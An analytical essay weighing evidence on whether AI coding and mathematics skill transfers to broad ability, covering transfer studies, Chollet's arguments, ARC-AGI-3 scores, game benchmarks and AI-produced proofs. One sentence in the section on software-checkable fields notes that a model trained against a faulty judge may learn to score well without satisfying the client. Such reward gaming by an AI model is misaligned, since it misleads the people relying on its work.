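The argument for broad ability is weak where it assumes that "planning" is the same skill in every job. A model might plan a software repair well because it was trained on thousands of repairs, and that training may be little help in planning a clinical trial. Researchers could check this by training a model on one subject and testing it on another.

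### Training on one subject and testing on another

An early experiment of this kind looked at the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared small models trained with and without computer code in the data. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on world knowledge, and performance on code was 12 times as high. The percentages are relative gains, so a score of 50% would rise to at most about 54% in reasoning and 52% in knowledge.

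Later experiments mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used only mathematics problems to train two models that could already reason step by step. The smaller model gained 14.6 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The larger one gained 17.2 and 5.8 points. The programming gains are clear evidence of transfer, but mathematics and contest programming are similar, and software can check the answers in both.

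Whether gains carry over to other subjects also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over. They then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability. Two developers could therefore report the same gain in mathematics even though only one of their models had improved more widely.

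Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six subjects for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on problems from other subjects, but improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and working with tables unless they trained on those directly. The researchers attribute this difference to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in models' initial training. Practice in one subject may then help a model use what it already knows about another, but do little for a subject it knows poorly.

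Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Barriers* by training models on one field at a time. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to their training but inconsistently on others, and the gains sometimes disappeared on problems that required a different kind of reasoning.

These results support a moderate version of the argument from shared skills. Training on code or mathematics helps with other tasks, but mostly related ones. All five studies used models far weaker than today's best, and none measured the effect on office work like that in GDPval. Stronger models may transfer more of what they learn. Developers could test this on their own models, since they know what is in the training data.

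### Chollet's case that developers can buy skill

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has made the best-known argument against treating benchmark scores as signs of intelligence. As Krakauer summarizes it, enough training data can buy skill without any general ability to reason. The argument has three premises:

1. With enough practice, a system can become skilled at almost any task.
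2. Developers can get practice material for the tasks that benchmarks test.
3. The resulting skill need not help with anything else.

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports Chollet's view that the focus on ever-larger language models blurred the line between memorized skills and general intelligence. The abstract of Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, goes further, claiming that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization."

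A result on his own test supports the first premise. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model is tiny by current standards (Frieder's system uses one with 176 billion parameters). It presumably can't write a memo or repair software, so a system can evidently score 36% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles without broad ability.

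There is good evidence for the second premise in coding, where one public collection alone has more than 21,000 practice tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers are also paying for practice material in other industries.

The third premise is the weakest. Mathematics training improved programming in Nvidia's experiment, so practice at one task can help with another. Chollet's argument requires only the weaker claim that practice *need not* help elsewhere, as with Huan and colleagues' imitation-trained models. But this weaker claim shows only that a coding score can't prove general ability, not that the model lacks it.

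Someone might accept all three premises and still expect AI to become very broad. If developers can pay to train any skill into a model, they can do so for a great many skills. Epoch AI considers this possible and doubts that anything in principle limits how many kinds of task developers can include in training. But developers would have to pay for each gain separately, so progress would continue only as long as they kept investing.

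Whether a model has broad ability or many separately trained skills matters most for work that no developer has a reason to train on. Suppose an insurer handles claims in a way that no other company does. A model with separately trained skills may do well on every published office test and still handle these claims badly, while a model that learns efficiently should pick up the procedure from the handbook and a few examples.

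### Fields where software can check the answer

Coding suits reinforcement learning especially well because a program can run hidden tests on millions of attempts without human reviewers, whereas a lawyer would have to judge each legal memo. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that current methods can reliably automate a task only if the model already has enough relevant knowledge and gets feedback that software can verify. On this view, coding is an unusually favorable area for AI, and a forecast for all office work based on coding scores would be too optimistic.

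Recent gains in office work are evidence against the strictest version of this view. Scores have risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which includes animations and 3D models that no simple program can grade. Judge models can also provide feedback where hidden tests can't, but they are less reliable, and a model trained against a faulty judge may learn to produce work that scores well instead of work that satisfies the client.

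Models still seem to do better on work that can be checked than on other work. In Epoch AI's trial on its own jobs, models were best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgment.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's argument implies that a better test would use tasks nobody could have practiced. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, attempts this with short turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and intends the games to measure part of that ability.

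Models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 replays and found, for example, that the models often correctly noticed what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the benchmark. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI traced much of the failure to the scaffold, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in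 which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

ARC Prize has since reported results from two set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own system for keeping the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's memory system |
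|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. Reasoning effort made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score only when its memory was limited. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with OpenAI's memory system it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

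Only the column for the standard conditions compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. The second column is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while a model under the standard conditions loses its reasoning after every move.

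GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took to finish each level. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games, because it thought models would need to explore more.

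These results are strong evidence against the claim that current models only repeat what they have practiced. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's argument, which takes account of practice before the test as well as during it. The action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out earlier training. If a developer had trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model would need few actions in a new one, just as an experienced player would.

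Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened. Chollet predicted in February that scores would rise fast if large developers targeted the test directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's 2025 analysis provides some evidence of earlier exposure to ARC material. It found that models used the correct mapping between numbers and colors in the older puzzles without being told what it was.

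Some scores also reflect the skill of the people who designed the system, not just the ability of the model. Frieder's system scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games, but it combined many design choices, and one version used a model further trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than discovering existing rules.

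### An old video game, its sequel and an obscure board game

Commercial games are another way to separate knowledge from ability. Slay the Spire, in which players build a deck of cards and fight a series of battles, is nearly a decade old, and there is a lot of advice about it online. Slay the Spire 2 came out in 2026, so models have learned much less about it. Epoch AI had models play both games by clicking on the screen without help.

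Mantell and Stewart report these win rates at each game's hardest setting:

| Player | Original game | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | About 95% |

Astra did better in the sequel, but so did people, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The human results allow a rough adjustment. Top players' odds of winning rise from 85:15 to 95:5, a factor of about 3.4. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won 41% of its games in the sequel. It won 35%, so being less familiar with the sequel may have lowered its win rate a little, but by far too little for familiarity to explain its success.

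This adjustment assumes that the change in difficulty affects people and models equally. The sequel also has the same basic design as the original, so some of the old advice should still apply. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the models didn't simply memorize one game, but weaker evidence that they can learn new ones.

Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the original game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none.

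Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, is a better test of learning because so little has been written about it. Epoch AI gave models the rulebook and let them play the same opening section repeatedly, with notes to help them remember. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also poor at limiting "fatigue," which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. They took 2.1 points per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Detailed advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21.

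Both models were excellent at programming by the standards of the time, but their coding ability clearly did not carry over to a new task. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

That conclusion needs updating. According to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned it, because a player who relies on it can ignore most of the tactics the test is supposed to measure. But the best human player in the study had found the same trick, so Astra's discovery was legitimate and quite impressive.

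Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also describes a more direct measure of learning, the difference between a model's score after eight practice games and its score with no practice. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. This change since July is hard to attribute to memorized advice. Models now beat the average human participant and occasionally match the best, though only 13 people finished the study.

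### Proofs and proteins

General-purpose models have also produced new results in mathematics and biology. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which the company denies having seen. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

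No model could have memorized these proofs, because they didn't exist yet, which rules out the simplest form of contamination. The proofs also show that models can contribute at the highest level in a field other than coding or office work.

Formal proofs written by models are strong evidence that the models have more than one skill. They don't show that coding practice produced the mathematical ability, because developers also train models heavily on mathematics. They also provide little evidence about fields where checking is difficult, because software can check a formal proof just as it can check a program.

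Protein design gives better evidence on that point, because no program can determine whether a protein works. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's models designed new proteins through reasoning and code, which usually requires specialized biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to all five targets, and UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs bound.

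Specialized models still helped supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the success is partly due to them. Running the specialized models on the same targets without GPT-6.2 would show how much the general model added. As with mathematics, outsiders don't know how much biology OpenAI included in training.

### Why a model can prove theorems and fail at office work

Models solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics in the same autumn that none of them met Epoch AI's ordinary standard for staff work. Critics of claims of broad ability point to this unevenness, because a person who could solve those problems could almost certainly learn to do the staff work.

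Part of the answer may be that the two kinds of work require different success rates. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that any success rate might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs, while for an autopilot the last fraction of a percent may matter most. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem, ten thousand independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one proof, and a proof checker could pick it out. An agent that gets a client's accounts right once in 1,000 attempts is useless, because someone would have to find the correct version.

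A poor scaffold can also make a model look more uneven than it is, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol. But poor scaffolds can't explain all of the unevenness, because the models in Epoch AI's trial had plenty of background material and still struggled to design informative experiments.

Uneven results don't rule out broad ability, but they make averages misleading, since a model can be far above the human level in one field and below it in another. A reader who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job learns more from a test of that job than from very high scores in other fields.

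### Whether faster AI research will widen ability later

Another argument is that coding scores are especially important even if the skill doesn't transfer, because AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments. If models speed up that work, developers can improve their next models sooner, including in fields where current ones are weak. Chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement, quoted in Import AI, saying that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They add that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

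The argument holds only if coding skill speeds up research, faster research produces better models, and the improvement extends to other kinds of work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* supports the first two. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

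Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment.

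By late November, the company's position seemed to have shifted. The News International reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different models or periods, or reflect different standards, since a formal measurement requires more than a manager's impression. The evidence for faster research is therefore stronger at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, and one company's experience may not apply to others.

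The inference to other kinds of work has the least support. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where models were already strongest. Faster research should improve everything if a single underlying ability drives most scores, but it would only make each ability easier to add if abilities are largely separate.

Some of the work of adding a skill may also not involve programming. Suppose a developer needs six months of research and then six months of collecting examples from professionals to teach a model a new kind of office work. Doubling the speed of research would shorten the project from 12 months to nine, so the model would gain such skills only a third faster. AI might speed up the collection of examples too, but clients and laboratories would still need time to judge the results.

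Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion is about future models. Anthropic made a similar distinction in November, when it announced that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A high coding score today may be a reason to expect broader models next year, but it doesn't make the current model better at nursing, negotiation or law.
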